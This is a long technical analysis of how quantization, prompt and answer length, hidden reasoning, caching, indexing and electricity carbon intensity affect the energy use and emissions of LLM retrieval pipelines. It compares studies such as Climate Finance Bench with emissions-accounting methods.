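Delavande and colleagues ran seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, on an H100. They tested 32-bit and 16-bit weights, as well as the 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) formats of bitsandbytes. The prompts averaged about 1,200 tokens, and most answers had between 10 and 300. They measured the energy of prefill by stopping some runs after the first token, then subtracted it from the energy of complete runs to get the energy of decoding.

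During decoding, 4-bit weights used about as much energy per token as 32-bit weights, and 8-bit weights often used two to three times as much. Unpacking the quantized weights explains at most part of this, because 16-bit weights need no unpacking and also saved almost nothing over 32-bit weights. The time between kernels probably mattered more than the time spent reading weights, since an H100 can read 16 GB in about 5 milliseconds.

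Lower precision helped much more in prefill. For the larger models, going from 32 bits to 16 or 8 cut GPU energy by up to a factor of four, because the H100 has circuits called tensor cores that multiply lower-precision numbers very quickly. Time fell by up to a factor of ten, but energy fell less because tensor cores draw more power. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters gained little or nothing, and some used slightly more energy at 16 bits.

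Basta's thesis seems more favourable to quantization. It compares ten methods on four Nvidia GPUs (the H100, A100, A6000 and L4), using five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two of its four tasks need only a one-token answer, and the other two require Python code or step-by-step maths solutions. Energy savings reached fourfold on the one-token tasks but were small on the longer ones.

Basta then varied the prompt and answer lengths directly. With a 1,000-token prompt and a one-token answer, Llama 2 7B in bitsandbytes' 8-bit format used 3.6 times less energy than the uncompressed model for a single request, and about 6.2 times less per request in a batch of eight. The savings grew with longer prompts and shrank with longer answers. Retrieval queries also have long inputs and short outputs, so the 8-bit format looks promising for document pipelines.

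The evidence that 4-bit quantization saves energy is weakened by two findings: the largest savings came from 8-bit methods, and NF4's savings were inconsistent. In the test with 1,000 input tokens and one output token, NF4 used less energy than the uncompressed model only in the batch of eight. GPTQ and AWQ did better. Two other methods, HQQ and Quanto, used more energy than the uncompressed model at both 4 and 8 bits.

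The baseline matters even more, because Basta compares every method with 32-bit weights, while people normally run models in 16 bits. Delavande and colleagues cut prefill energy by up to a factor of four just by going from 32 bits to 16, so an ordinary 16-bit model might have matched many of the savings in the thesis without any quantization. Basta chose 32 bits to avoid mixing 16-bit rounding errors with quantization errors. That is reasonable for studying accuracy, but we cannot tell from the thesis whether 4-bit weights use less energy than 16-bit ones.

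The results for bitsandbytes' 8-bit format look contradictory, since it was among Basta's best methods but used two to three times the energy of 32-bit weights in the decode tests by Delavande and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments help to explain this:

- **Phase.** Basta's largest savings come from tasks that are almost entirely prefill, and Delavande and colleagues also found that 8-bit weights saved energy in prefill.
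- **Hardware.** Basta ran many of the tests on an A6000, which reads memory at about a quarter of the H100's speed. Reading the weights takes up more of each decode step, so smaller weights save more time.
- **Batch size.** Delavande and colleagues compared the formats on single requests. Most of Basta's methods became somewhat more efficient relative to the baseline in batches of up to eight.
- **Kernels.** When Basta gave the model a one-token prompt and asked for 1,000 tokens, GPTQ was the most efficient 4-bit method, while HQQ and Quanto used about four times as much energy as the uncompressed model.

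Neither study reproduces the conditions in *Climate Finance Bench*, which used an older GPU without tensor cores. The closest result is Basta's test of NF4 with a 1,000-token prompt, where a single request used at least as much energy as with 32-bit weights. A fourfold saving over 16-bit weights is therefore unlikely to come from quantization alone.

### Measurements in llama.cpp and Ollama

Basta and Delavande and colleagues used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is convenient for research but not especially fast. Many people instead run 4-bit models with llama.cpp or Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp. These have kernels designed for low-bit files, and measurements of their energy use are more encouraging.

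In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) ran 24 versions of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder with Ollama on a MacBook Air M2. The models solved short programming problems, and sensors estimated the power of the processor, GPU and memory. This table compares Q4_K_M with 16-bit weights.

| Model size | File size, 16-bit to 4-bit (GB) | Energy per output token, 16-bit (mJ) | Energy per output token, 4-bit (mJ) | Saving |
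|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.99 to 0.40 | 110 | 93 | 15% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.10 to 0.99 | 284 | 157 | 45% |
| 3 billion | 6.20 to 1.90 | 470 | 294 | 37% |

The two larger files shrank by more than two thirds, but energy fell by less than half. Energy also did not fall steadily as precision decreased. The 5-bit version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 236 millijoules per token, while the 8-bit version used 203. The sensors covered only 28% to 53% of the laptop's total power, and Patodiya ran each version once per benchmark, so small differences may not be real. The prompts were also short, so decoding took up most of the run, which favours 4-bit weights.

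The 7-billion-parameter model, the closest in size to Llama 3.1 8B, was too large to run at 16 bits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Its 4-bit version used 23% less energy per token than its 8-bit version.

The energy advantage of 4-bit over 8-bit weights is smaller on data-centre GPUs. Abkin and colleagues at Texas A&M University ran llama.cpp on an A100 and found that 4-bit weights used 6% to 16% less energy per token. Phillips Ortega, Leon-Vega and Tosato (2026), in *Characterizing Energy Consumption in Large Language Models through Design Space Exploration*, compared the same two formats on three generations of GPU and on a server without a GPU. They tested four models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters and measured the power of the whole server.

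| Hardware | Energy of 4-bit run divided by 8-bit run | Median speed, 4-bit relative to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 0.46 to 0.90 | 1.37 |
| A100 (2020) | Mostly near 1.0; one model 0.39 | 1.26 |
| H100 (2022) | 0.92 to 1.21 | 1.16 |
| Processor only | 0.88 to 1.20 | 1.20 |

Newer GPUs gained less, as expected if faster memory leaves less time to save on memory reads. The GPU energy figures are weak, however, because most runs on the A100 and H100 were so short that the meter took only one power reading. The CPU runs lasted about five minutes and had many readings, but even in those runs the 4-bit model sometimes used more energy than the 8-bit one.

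Results from the Transformers library are worse. In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026) tested 13 quantization set-ups on six models that repaired faulty Java code. Memory use fell by up to 85%, but running time and energy use rose, which the researchers attribute to poor use of the hardware. Patodiya notes that studies with Ollama found that quantized models used less energy than 16-bit ones, while two with Transformers found that quantization increased energy use. Energy use also rose in Smits and Walkowiak's retrieval pipeline, where the 4-bit model used twice as much energy per question as the original.

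A saving per token can also disappear if the compressed model writes more tokens. Abkin and colleagues tested this with agents. One task was to write a database query that summarises sales. The 4-bit model used 14% less energy per token than the 8-bit one but needed 59% more tokens. Energy outside the model calls grew less, by a factor of 0.94 relative to the 8-bit runs:

0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29

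The 4-bit model therefore used 29% more energy to complete the task, and in the worst case it used 3.5 times as much as the 8-bit model. A retrieval pipeline that calls the model once and caps the answer at 512 tokens limits this increase, but the comparison should still use energy per answer. These results are not a reason to avoid quantization in llama.cpp, because Abkin and colleagues also tested 16-bit weights and never found that they clearly used less energy than the quantized versions.

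If 4-bit weights saved 37% to 45% of the energy, as Patodiya measured, instead of 75%, Llama 3.1 8B's emissions in *Climate Finance Bench* would fall from 2.79 g to between 1.5 and 1.8 g. GPT-4o's estimated emissions would then be four to five times as high as Llama's, instead of ten times. If the starting figure were the 1.5 g in the paper's worked example instead of 2.79 g, they would be about eight times as high. Both ratios use the upper estimate for GPT-4o.

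### Fitting on a smaller machine

Quantization can also save energy indirectly by letting a model run on less hardware. Mistral NeMo 12B fitted on the P100 only in its 4-bit version, which needed 9 GB. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 19 GB at 4.88 bits per weight and fits on a 24 GB graphics card, while the 16-bit version takes up 61 GB and needs a data-centre GPU or several cards.

For a lightly used pipeline, the indirect saving may be larger than the direct one, because a GPU can use far more energy idling than answering questions. But the organisation gets the indirect saving only if quantization changes which machine it runs, for example by letting it do without a second GPU. An analyst who loads a 4-bit model onto the same graphics card as before gets only the direct saving.

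People may also be tempted to use the freed memory to run a larger model. Patodiya compared a 7-billion-parameter model in a 2-bit format with a 3-billion-parameter model in 4 bits. The larger model solved 363 of 542 problems and the smaller one 366, but the larger one used twice as much energy per solved problem. Based on estimates of the laptop's total power, it used 1.66 to 1.81 times as much.

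A better use of the memory is to process more questions at once. On a 24 GB card, an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights leaves room for two retrieval prompts with a 3 GB cache each. At 4 bits, the model takes up 6 GB and leaves room for six. An organisation that queues its questions could then process three times as many each time the card reads the weights.

Providers can quantize their models too, so comparing a 4-bit local model with a hosted model assumed to use 16 bits counts the savings from quantization only for the local model. Quantization probably saves hosted models less energy in decode, because the requests in a full batch already share each read of the weights. With 20 full retrieval prompts in a batch, 4-bit weights reduce the data read by only about 16%. Yang and colleagues also note that the speed advantage of ordinary 4-bit methods shrinks in large batches. But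 a provider can still save energy by running the model on fewer GPUs, as in the Haverford example with 8-bit weights.

### Accuracy loss

The change of at most two percentage points in *Climate Finance Bench* is reassuring because it comes from a real retrieval pipeline. But two points is only about seven of the 330 questions, so chance could hide a true loss of a few points. The comparison also used minimal retrieval, and compressed models may do worse with hybrid retrieval.

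In Basta's results, the loss depends on the method and the model. In one of the tests, MNLI, the model must judge whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a model has to do with retrieved text.

| Model | 32-bit | 8-bit (bitsandbytes) | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | NF4, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.7% | 42.4% |
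| Phi 3.5 Mini | 74.7% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5% | 84.3% | 81.6% | 81.2% | 77.7% |

Llama 2's score hardly fell, but it had little room to fall, because guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. Qwen lost almost seven points with NF4 and about three with AWQ. Scores fell more on other tasks. Phi 3.5 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, solved 52% of the Python problems uncompressed and 17% with NF4.

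The llama.cpp format did better in Patodiya's tests. For models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, Q4_K_M scored within three points of the highest-precision version tested at each size. But a 3-bit version of the 3-billion-parameter model solved only 7 of the 542 problems, a failure that users could not have predicted from its file size or energy per token.

Quantization can also change individual answers without changing overall accuracy. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that a model and its quantized version could repair similar numbers of programs but largely different ones. An organisation that has checked its pipeline's answers to a standard set of questions would need to check them again after quantizing the model.

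Long prompts are the main remaining concern. According to research that Abkin and colleagues cite, 4-bit models lose more accuracy on long inputs and scored 10% to 15% lower in simulated science experiments and text games. Tests with short passages, such as MNLI, cannot measure how well a model handles 12 chunks of a company report. The best test is to run the 4-bit and 16-bit versions on the organisation's own documents with full-length prompts.

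If the 4-bit version does worse, 8 bits may be a good compromise. Most of Basta's 8-bit results were within 2.5% of the uncompressed model's accuracy. In llama.cpp's 8-bit format, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 8.5 GB, so it fits on a 16 GB card along with the cache for a full retrieval prompt. Based on the measurements on the A100 and the MacBook, the 8-bit version would use roughly 6% to 30% more energy per token than the 4-bit version.

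## What long prompts and long answers add

A retrieval prompt is longer than its answer, whereas a chat message is usually a sentence or two and often shorter than the reply. With 12 full chunks, a *Climate Finance Bench* prompt has 24,576 tokens, or roughly 18,000 English words, and the model processes at least 48 input tokens for each token it generates.

### The energy of reading the prompt

Most of the work in prefill follows from the rule of two operations per parameter per token:

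**operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × input tokens**

Turning operations into energy takes assumptions about the chip. Suppose an H100 draws its full 700 watts and performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak. This speed is fairly cautious. In a test by Wang and colleagues, an A100 took 1.24 seconds to process 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model, which works out to about two thirds of that chip's peak. For a full retrieval prompt, the sum gives:

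- for 8 billion parameters, 393 trillion operations, 0.98 seconds and 0.19 Wh
- for 100 billion active parameters, 4,915 trillion operations, 12.3 seconds and 2.4 Wh

The second size is Epoch AI's guess for GPT-4o. A provider would split the work across several GPUs to answer sooner, but the total GPU time would be at least as long.

The sum leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes about 2 × layers × width × tokens² operations, where width is the length of the vector that represents each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so attention adds 158 trillion operations and raises the total from 0.19 to 0.27 Wh. Attention adds proportionally less in larger models at this length. It adds about 23% for Llama 3.3 70B, and a similar increase would bring the 100-billion-parameter model to about 2.9 Wh.

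Epoch AI's estimates for long inputs are higher: about 2.5 Wh for a GPT-4o query with 10,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 input tokens. If part of the energy use rises with the length of the prompt and another part with its square, these two figures imply about 6 Wh for 24,576 tokens. Some of the difference is because Epoch AI includes power for the rest of the server and the building, using 1,050 watts per GPU instead of 700. The rest is probably because it assumes a lower speed.

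Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, estimate GPU energy from the number of operations and the amount of data moved. Their method gives about 0.19 Wh for the arithmetic of the 8-billion-parameter model's prefill, including attention. This is close to the sum above partly by luck, because two differences nearly cancel: they assume 0.52 picojoules per operation instead of 1.75, but count six operations per parameter per token instead of two. Six is the usual count for training, which also involves computing how to adjust the weights. Their estimates were within 5% to 27% of measured values for 500-token prompts with 500-token answers, but they did not test the method on long prompts.

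Vartziotis and colleagues also offer a simpler version for models whose design is unknown. In it, they assume that above 10,240 input tokens, an input token takes four times as much energy as an output token, which would put the two prompts at 0.68 and 8.5 Wh. Measurements in *Towards Green AI: Decoding the Energy of LLM Inference in Software Development* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) contradict this assumption. CodeLlama 7B, running on an Nvidia A10, a mid-range data-centre GPU, used about 0.04 joules per input token and 7.8 joules per output token. At that rate, reading 24,576 tokens would take about 0.27 Wh, which supports the simple sum.

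Older hardware uses much more energy. The P100 in *Climate Finance Bench* takes at least 21 seconds to read a full prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model, using about 1.4 Wh at its rated power. That is 60% of what the 100-billion-parameter model would use on H100s, though the smaller model is less than a tenth of the size. A small model keeps most of its advantage on long prompts only on a reasonably modern chip.

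### When prefill matters

Wang and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that prefill contributes negligibly to energy use. When they lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens and kept the answer at 256 tokens, total energy use stayed at about 440 joules. The longest prompt in this test was only eight times the length of the answer.

Even so, prefill should have measurably increased energy use. A model of about 7 billion parameters, the size that fits the researchers' energy figures, should need roughly 50 joules to process 2,048 tokens on an A100, more than a tenth of the total. But prefill would last only about 0.14 seconds, and the researchers read the power meter every 0.1 seconds, so they may have missed much of it. In another test, with 128-token answers, they found that prefill took longer than decode once the prompt passed about 2,000 tokens. Such a long prefill is hard to reconcile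 with negligible energy use, unless the two tests used different batch sizes.

Solovyeva and Castor measured prefill and decode separately for ten models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, one request at a time. The next table compares their results with calculated values for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. The calculated rows use 0.19 Wh for prefill and the decode energy from the earlier batching example, which was 4.0 joules per token for one request and 0.79 for a batch of 20.

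| Case | Input tokens | Output tokens | Prefill's share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, measured | 16 to 2,048 | 256 | Not detected |
| Solovyeva and Castor, measured | 4,100 to 5,600 | Up to 300 | 5% to 23% |
| Solovyeva and Castor, measured | 4,100 to 5,600 | 10 | 65% to 84% |
| Calculated, one request | 24,576 | 512 | 25% |
| Calculated, one request | 24,576 | 100 | 63% |
| Calculated, batch of 20 | 24,576 | 512 | 63% |
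| Calculated, batch of 20 | 24,576 | 100 | 90% |

The results agree once prompt and answer lengths are taken into account. Prefill uses a small share of the energy in chat and a large share when a long prompt gets a short answer. Its share is also larger on a busy server, because batching saves energy mainly in decode.

Long prompts also make decoding use more energy because the key-value cache is larger, but in Solovyeva and Castor's tests the increase varied by model. Going from short prompts to ones of several thousand tokens raised the energy per output token at the start of decoding by about half for some models and by only 1.3% for Phi4-4B.

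### Estimates that count only the answer

Some widely used estimates leave out prefill. OpenGateLLM is a French government gateway to language models. According to its documentation, *Environmental footprint*, the gateway gives EcoLogits the model's size, the number of output tokens, the response time and the server's location, but not the number of input tokens. The response time includes prompt processing, so the estimate may indirectly capture a little of the prefill energy.

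On the EcoLogits GitHub page, a user named leokeba pointed out that retrieval prompts can be very large compared with the response and doubted that the tool was adequate for them yet. Another user, RameezI, asked in *Energy Estimation Accuracy with Input Tokens* why the estimate ignored the input. One reply suggested a very rough rule that processing 30 input tokens takes as much energy as generating one output token. By that rule, a full retrieval prompt takes as much energy as 819 output tokens, and a query with a 300-token answer would use 3.7 times the energy estimated from the answer alone.

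The energy used to read the prompt, which the EcoLogits formulas leave out, grows with the size of the model. For a 300-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters, the Haverford version of the formulas gave about 0.6 Wh. Reading a full retrieval prompt would add about 2.4 Wh, four times that amount. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the same chip, reading the same prompt would add 0.19 Wh.

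*Climate Finance Bench* leaves out the prompt's energy only for the hosted models, because the running times it uses for the local ones include prefill. At 349 gCO2e/kWh, another 2.4 Wh for the prompt would add 0.83 g per question. GPT-4o's upper estimate would rise from 7.18 to about 8.0 g. The rough lower figure of 1.9 g, inferred earlier from the spread of EcoLogits' estimates, would rise to 2.7 g, nearly four times the 4-bit Llama's emissions. Leaving out the prompt therefore offsets part of the overstatement from using EcoLogits' maximum. The correction would be smaller if many chunks were not full.

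No fixed energy value per output token is accurate for all prompt and answer lengths. *Determining Energy Efficiency Sweet Spots in Production LLM Inference* (2026) found on H100s that energy per generated token is lowest at certain combinations of input and output length, a pattern that a linear formula can't reproduce. An estimate for a retrieval pipeline therefore needs both the input and output token counts, and preferably energy measurements at similar lengths.

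### Retrieval and step-by-step answers in the O-RAN study

Conger, Scollar and colleagues (2026), in *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG*, measured how much retrieval and longer answers add to the running time and emissions of small models. Their test set has 13,952 multiple-choice questions about O-RAN, a set of open specifications for mobile network equipment. A language model wrote the questions from 116 specification documents. For the running time and emissions measurements, the researchers used 500 questions at each of three difficulty levels and estimated emissions with CodeCarbon.

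They compared no retrieval, ordinary retrieval and a method they call contextual retrieval. The contextual method runs four searches per question, each with one of the possible answers added to the question, and merges the results. They also compared prompting for a direct answer with prompting for step-by-step reasoning. The table covers the medium-difficulty questions.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy, no retrieval | gCO2e, no retrieval | Accuracy, contextual retrieval | gCO2e, contextual retrieval |
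|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Direct | 62.4% | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Step by step | 57.6% | 0.18 | 72.9% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Direct | 70.4% | 0.02 | 78.6% | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Step by step | 65.8% | 0.31 | 82.4% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | Direct | 69.5% | 0.68 | 87.2% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | Step by step | 69.7% | 0.71 | 86.9% | 0.83 |

With direct answers, retrieval tripled Qwen2.5's emissions, but the increase was only 0.04 g per question, and accuracy rose by eight points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised emissions far more, often 5 to 10 times for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, according to Conger and colleagues. Their figures show increases of about 4.5 to 6 times when the models had retrieved text, and 15 to 17 times for Qwen2.5 without it.

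The researchers' table has exceptions to their statement that emissions were consistently lowest without retrieval. When Qwen2.5 reasoned step by step, it emitted 0.28 to 0.32 g per question with the contextual method and 0.30 to 0.34 g without retrieval. It also finished slightly sooner on average with the contextual method. Useful passages may have let it reach an answer in fewer steps.

These figures exclude the search. Conger and colleagues justify this by saying the search was identical in all set-ups, but the contextual method runs four searches per question and the baseline runs none. The accuracy gains may also be hard to reproduce in practice, because someone asking about a document rarely has four candidate answers to search with.

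### Hidden reasoning

Qwen3 4B emitted 10 to 14 times as much carbon as the larger Qwen2.5 7B when both had retrieved text and the prompt asked for a direct answer. Qwen3 has a built-in thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. It took about 28 seconds per question, compared with less than two for Qwen2.5. An application may hide this reasoning from the user, but the model still generates it, and each token takes decode energy.

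A smaller model can lose its energy advantage by writing modestly more tokens. At the energy per token that Zähl and colleagues measured, Qwen3.5 4B would use more energy than Qwen2.5 7B once it wrote 28% more tokens.

The same can happen between a local model and a much larger hosted one. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, serving one user on an H100 with a full retrieval prompt, would use about 4 joules per token it writes. A hosted model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2.4 Wh to read the prompt and, by Epoch AI's estimate for 500 tokens, 0.3 Wh to answer directly. The local model would pass that total, about 2.7 Wh, after writing about 2,300 tokens of reasoning and answer.

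Reasoning models often write more than that. Oviedo and colleagues modelled a reasoning workload with a median of 5,000 output tokens instead of 300. According to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*, this raised the median energy for large models from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh per query. Epoch AI found a smaller increase in output tokens in an informal test of five questions, where OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini each wrote just over 2.5 times as many as GPT-4o.

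Generating more tokens does not always improve accuracy. When Solovyeva and Castor raised the answer limit from 10 to 300 tokens on questions about computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B used nearly nine times as much energy and answered 18 of the 50 questions correctly instead of 17. Three of their ten models also kept writing after they had finished the task. Preventing this extra output in a code-writing test saved 44% to 89% of the energy without reducing accuracy. A token limit also helps, but if it is too low, a reasoning model may reach it before giving an answer.

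### Caching and shorter prompts

A server can avoid some prefill by keeping the key-value cache from an earlier request, which is called prompt caching or prefix caching. A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so ordinary caching works only for the part of a new prompt that exactly matches the start of an old one. Wang and colleagues found that prefill time rises roughly in line with the number of uncached tokens. If 90% of a long prompt is already cached, most of the prefill energy should be saved, though the model still has to read the whole cache as it generates the answer.

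Caching works very well when software keeps sending the same text. Source Library, a project that has used AI to process millions of pages, published token counts for its use of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. About 96% of the input tokens came from the cache. A coding agent sends its growing conversation back to the model at every step, so most of each prompt has been sent before.

Retrieval pipelines benefit less from caching because each question retrieves different passages. In *Climate Finance Bench*, the fixed instructions and sample answers come first, but they make up only about 1% of a full prompt. The retrieved chunks follow, and if the first one differs, nothing cached after it can be reused. Follow-up questions in the same conversation can reuse the passages if the pipeline doesn't search again.

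An organisation with many questions about one report could instead put the whole report at the start of every prompt and cache it, so that the model processes it only once. By Epoch AI's figures, reading 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages, takes almost 40 Wh. That is about 4 Wh per question over the ten questions that *Climate Finance Bench* asks about each report, compared with about 6 Wh for a new 24,576-token prompt. With fewer than about seven questions, ordinary retrieval would use less energy. The comparison leaves out the extra energy for reading the much larger cache during decode, and it assumes the provider keeps the cache until the last question.

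Sending fewer or shorter passages saves energy on every question. Cutting the prompt from 12 full chunks to four would reduce the main prefill energy use of the 100-billion-parameter model from 2.4 to 0.8 Wh. It would also shrink the key-value cache to a third, so the server could fit more requests in a batch. However, sending less text risks leaving out the passage that contains the answer. Mankour and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers in their benchmark to the right passage never reaching the model.

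A reranker can help choose which passages to drop, and it uses little energy. By the same calculation as before, a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters would need about 0.014 Wh to read 12 full chunks. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about as much to read one chunk, and the 100-billion-parameter model uses 14 times as much to read one. Reranking therefore makes up for its own energy use if it lets the pipeline leave out a single chunk.

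### Indexing and search

Mankour and colleagues report that building their index emitted 0.10 kg, which they describe as about a hundredfold below the footprint of the hosted models. A run of 330 questions emitted 2.37 kg with GPT-4o and 2.69 kg with Claude, about 24 to 27 times as much as building the index. The ratio reaches a hundred only if one adds up the emissions from both models and both retrieval set-ups.

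Extracting the text from the PDFs probably caused most of these emissions. At 349 gCO2e/kWh, 0.10 kg corresponds to 0.29 kWh. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that an embedding model with roughly 300 million parameters uses about 1.2 millijoules per token on an H100, so 0.29 kWh could embed more than 800 million tokens. Thirty-three reports contain perhaps ten million at most, so embedding would be a small part of the total even on a much less efficient chip. An organisation that saves the extracted text can therefore change its embedding model later without adding much to its emissions.

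Mankour and colleagues acknowledge that indexing matters more when documents change often. If a pipeline rebuilt its whole index every night, indexing would emit more than the 4-bit Llama's answers on days with fewer than about 140 questions. Using the study's upper estimate for GPT-4o, the threshold would be 14. Updating only the changed documents avoids most of these emissions. One report accounts for about 3 g of the indexing emissions, as much as four or five answers from the 4-bit Llama, and a company normally publishes a sustainability report once a year.

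Searching a larger collection can also take more energy. Wang and colleagues tested a pipeline that stores its documents as a graph of linked facts. As the collection grew from 1.1 to 18 GB, the search on the processor took a larger share of the response time, mostly to compare vectors. Some pipelines search and call the model several times for one question. If each call includes a full set of passages and nothing is cached, three calls use three times the prefill energy of one.

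## How electricity supply and hardware manufacture change the comparison

Emissions per question depend on both energy use and the carbon intensity of the electricity, which can vary more than 80-fold. In SIGARCH's *It's not that easy bein' green*, David Patterson, a Google engineer who also worked on the Gemini measurements, gives values from about 10 gCO2e/kWh in Oslo to 840 in coal-powered West Virginia. The table applies several carbon intensities to the 0.24 Wh of a median Gemini prompt and to the 2 Wh implied by the 4-bit Llama's emissions.

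| Electricity | gCO2e/kWh | Emissions from 0.24 Wh (g) | Emissions from 2 Wh (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, mostly hydropower | 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Seattle, mostly hydropower | 80 | 0.019 | 0.16 |
| Implied by Google's figures | 125 | 0.030 | 0.25 |
| *Climate Finance Bench*, United States | 349 | 0.084 | 0.70 |
| CLEER, on-site gas generation | 640 | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| West Virginia, mostly coal | 840 | 0.20 | 1.68 |

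The 125 comes from dividing Google's 0.03 g by 0.24 Wh, so it includes emissions from making the hardware.

Sustainable AI Group uses a carbon intensity of 640 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.45, well above Google's 1.09. With those values, the median Gemini prompt would use 0.32 Wh and emit 0.20 g, almost seven times Google's emissions figure for the same computation.

On-site gas is a pessimistic default assumption for today's queries, but it may suit new data centres. *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026) reports that a selection of large US projects are seeking 70% of their power from fossil fuels, 15% from partly fossil grids and 15% from renewables. Joshi, a climate analyst and critic of the industry, also cites an estimate that half of Anthropic's queries run at a gas-powered site in Memphis. This is weak evidence because the estimate is based on payments to the site's owner. If it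 were right, and the other half ran on grids like those that supply Google, the average carbon intensity would be about 490 gCO2e/kWh.

### When the grid outweighs efficiency

A local model emits less than a hosted one when:

**local energy × local carbon intensity < hosted energy × hosted carbon intensity**

The next table gives the break-even point for three cases. The second uses the rough estimate of 2.7 Wh for a hosted model with 100 billion active parameters that reads a full retrieval prompt.

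| Case | Local energy (Wh) | Hosted energy (Wh) | The local option emits less if its carbon intensity is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, M1 laptop | 0.027 | 0.24 | Less than 8.9 times the server's |
| Retrieval prompt, 4-bit Llama on a P100 | 2 | 2.7 | Less than 1.35 times the server's |
| Short question, workstation with its model loaded all day | 24.2 | 0.24 | Less than a hundredth of the server's |

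In the first case, the laptop emits less almost anywhere. In the third, the hosted model emits less, even if the workstation is in Oslo (0.24 g) and the server runs on gas (0.15 g), because the workstation uses more power while idle than even the cleanest grid can make up for.

In the second case, which model emits less depends on the hosted model's electricity supply. The local model emits 0.70 g on a grid at 349 gCO2e/kWh. The hosted model would emit 0.22 g in Seattle, about a third as much, or 1.73 g on gas-fired electricity, about two and a half times as much.

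A local machine on a clean grid can also emit less than a much more efficient server on a dirtier one. If a local model used 2 Wh and a gas-powered server used 0.24 Wh for the same question, the local model would emit less on any grid below 77 gCO2e/kWh. Oslo's grid is well below that threshold, and Seattle's is slightly above it.

Someone running a model on their own machine knows which grid powers it. Mankour and colleagues point out that a request to OpenAI or Anthropic may be processed in Oregon, Virginia or Dublin, and that their own Kaggle sessions could run in Iowa one day and Belgium the next. Using a single US average for grid emissions therefore makes their estimates uncertain for both the hosted models and the models run on Kaggle.

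### Location-based and market-based accounting

Most companies calculate their emissions by the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standards organisation. Under its guidance, the same electricity can have two carbon intensities. The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method uses the intensity of the sources the company has contracted to buy from, so a company can lower its market-based figure by buying clean power.

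Google's figure of 0.03 g is market-based, meaning that it counts the company's clean-power purchases. Elsworth and colleagues start from a grid average of 345 gCO2e/kWh and subtract 251 for these purchases, which leaves 94. Without the subtraction, the electricity for a median prompt would count as 0.083 g instead of 0.023 g. The purchases also explain much of the recent improvement, since Google's market-based intensity fell by 30% from 2023 to 2024, while the intensity of the grids fell by only 6%.

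Whether such purchases reduce emissions depends on what the company buys. A producer of renewable power receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. A company can buy the certificate with the electricity, often under a long-term contract that helps finance a new plant. It can also buy the certificate alone, from a plant elsewhere on the continent that ran at a different time of year. Patterson argues that these "unbundled" certificates hardly reduce emissions, because they are cheap and give utilities little reason to build anything.

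By Patterson's figures for 2023, unbundled certificates covered 53% of Microsoft's energy use and 58% of Amazon's, but none of Google's. Microsoft's emissions were 8.1 billion kg by the location-based method and 0.4 billion kg by the market-based one. If that ratio held for a single query, the query's market-based emissions would be about one-twentieth of its location-based emissions. Patterson works for Google, which does best in this comparison, though the emissions totals come from the companies' own reports. Microsoft has since announced that it will stop buying unbundled certificates.

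Hourly matching is a stricter version of the market-based method. It counts clean power only if a plant delivers it to the company's local grid in the hour the company uses it. Patterson gives Google's 2023 carbon intensity under all three methods, which allows a comparison for one prompt.

| Method | Google's carbon intensity, 2023 (gCO2e/kWh) | Electricity emissions from 0.24 Wh (g) |
|---|---|---|
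| Market-based, annual matching | 135 | 0.032 |
| Hourly and local matching | 212 | 0.051 |
| Location-based | 366 | 0.088 |

Location-based figures are the safer starting point for comparing hosted and local models. Comparing a provider's market-based figure with a local figure based on the grid average credits only the provider for buying certificates, although an organisation can buy them for its own workstation too.

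### The revision of the rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol wants to tighten the market-based method but has not settled how. Its draft would have required large companies to match their clean power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour, and to buy from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses between October 2025 and January 2026, with low support for both requirements.

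Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that 22% of all respondents and 12% of businesses strongly supported hourly matching. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean power and would be hard to administer and audit. Supporters replied that looser rules let companies claim clean electricity that does little to change the grid.

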